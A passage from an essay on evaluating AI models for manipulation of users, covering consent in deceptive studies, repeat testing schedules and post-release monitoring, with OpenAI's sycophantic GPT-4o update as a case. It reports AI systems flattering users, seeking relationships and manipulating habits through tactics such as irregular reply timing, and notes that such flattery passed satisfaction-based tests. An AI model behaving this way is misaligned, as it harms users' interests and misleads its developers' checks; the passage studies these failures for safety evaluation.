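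Targeted recruitment also requires knowing whom to recruit. A developer can find people who gamble or who have recently lost a partner. But no questionnaire exists for a weakness that nobody has described, so the developer again needs 23,000 people per arm.

### Consent, harm and artificial settings

Telling participants beforehand that an assistant will try to manipulate them would put them on their guard and spoil most of these tests. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies and told participants the truth afterwards, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment as research on personalised AI assistance and revealed its real purpose at the end. In both cases, people agreed to take part without knowing that the research was about manipulation.

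This is easier to defend when the stakes are low. A debriefing can tell people that a fund never existed, but it may not undo a month of growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly educational material, a longer explanation at the end and a button for reporting harm during any conversation, which participants used only for technical problems. That is reassuring about sudden distress, but someone who is gradually forming a habit has no obvious moment to report it.

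The safeguards also limit what the tests can show. Sabour and colleagues responsibly excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, so we learn least from their results about the people who may be most at risk. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they measured small losses in place of large ones. A simulator that correctly predicts whether people will give up part of a bonus may still be wrong about whether they will give up their savings.

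Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a harmless goal to test a channel. For example, researchers could use an app that sends pictures of birds to test whether irregular reply times make people check an app more often. If they do, the channel exists, and the developer can see whether the simulator responds to it. This test doesn't measure how much damage the same tactic would do if a gambling company used it, and it only works for tactics somebody has thought of.

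Participants also know that they are in an experiment. They may be more suspicious than usual, or less careful because little depends on the outcome, so the test could understate or overstate how easily they are manipulated. Some weaknesses will hardly appear at all, because a paid session at a convenient hour does not recreate the circumstances of a customer who opens the savings app at two in the morning after losing a job.

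### When to repeat the tests

A fixed schedule is simple to set and hard to evade, but problems can start between tests. If the developer tests every twelve months and a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, the problem will exist for six months on average before the next test. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so an annual test would have skipped most of them.

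It makes more sense to repeat the tests after changes that could open a new channel or teach the agent a new strategy. The clearest case is a new training method, especially one that rewards the agent for live users' reactions. Another is a new medium. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned to an emotionally expressive voice talked to ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who could only type. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, the voice versions were associated with less emotional dependence than text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. A developer could not have found this pattern by testing only text. A new country or subject is also a reason to test again, given the differences that the DeepMind evaluation found.

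The developer should also repeat the test on people when it adopts a new underlying model or a new version of the simulator. A new model may use different strategies even if it scores well on the old simulated test. The developer must test the complete product because changes can interact, as OpenAI suspected they did in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic.

Scheduled tests are still useful because some changes happen gradually. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior toward users had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. People change too, and a trick that worked on them last year may have become widely known. A reasonable compromise is to run a short human test after each major change and at least once a year, and to run month-long trials less often.

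### Watching the system in use

Some weaknesses will appear only after release, when millions of people use the system in their own lives and for their own purposes. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful case because OpenAI published an account of what its tests had missed.

OpenAI had evaluated the update on collections of test questions and given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product. Both sets of results looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy specifically. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the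 model's instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The account shows that a test on real people can also miss manipulation, though it doesn't mention simulated users and so isn't evidence about them in particular. The A/B test included people who could be flattered, but it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Flattery can improve all of these, so the tester recorded its effect as a success. Human validation needs to measure satisfaction and also an outcome that reflects the person's interests, such as whether they made a worse decision.

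Monitoring worked quickly in this case partly because the flattery was obvious. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows language models, reported that several journalists had contacted him about it. Subtler influence might attract no complaints, since many people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found a manipulative agent helpful. If the savings assistant varied its reply times, the developer would see only that customers were opening the app more often, and might see this as a success.

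To detect such effects, the developer can first release an update to a random part of the public and compare those users with the rest. ChatGPT had enough users for this. According to OpenAI, it had 500 million a week at the time, and the two groups of 23,000 in the earlier example would have been less than one in ten thousand of them. But this is an experiment on people who have not agreed to be manipulated, and if the strategy works as in that example, it pushes 183 of them into a harmful choice before anyone can be confident that the strategy exists. The developer must also be able to observe the harmful choice, which people often make outside the app.

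OpenAI said it would introduce an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. Using volunteers solves part of the consent problem, though people who enjoy testing new software are probably not the ones most at risk from it. Their reports can still help uncover a weakness no one had thought of. Once somebody notices that customers check the app thirty times a day, the developer can add reply timing to the list of strategies, test its effect on consenting participants in comparison with a neutral agent, and find out whether the simulated customers respond to it.
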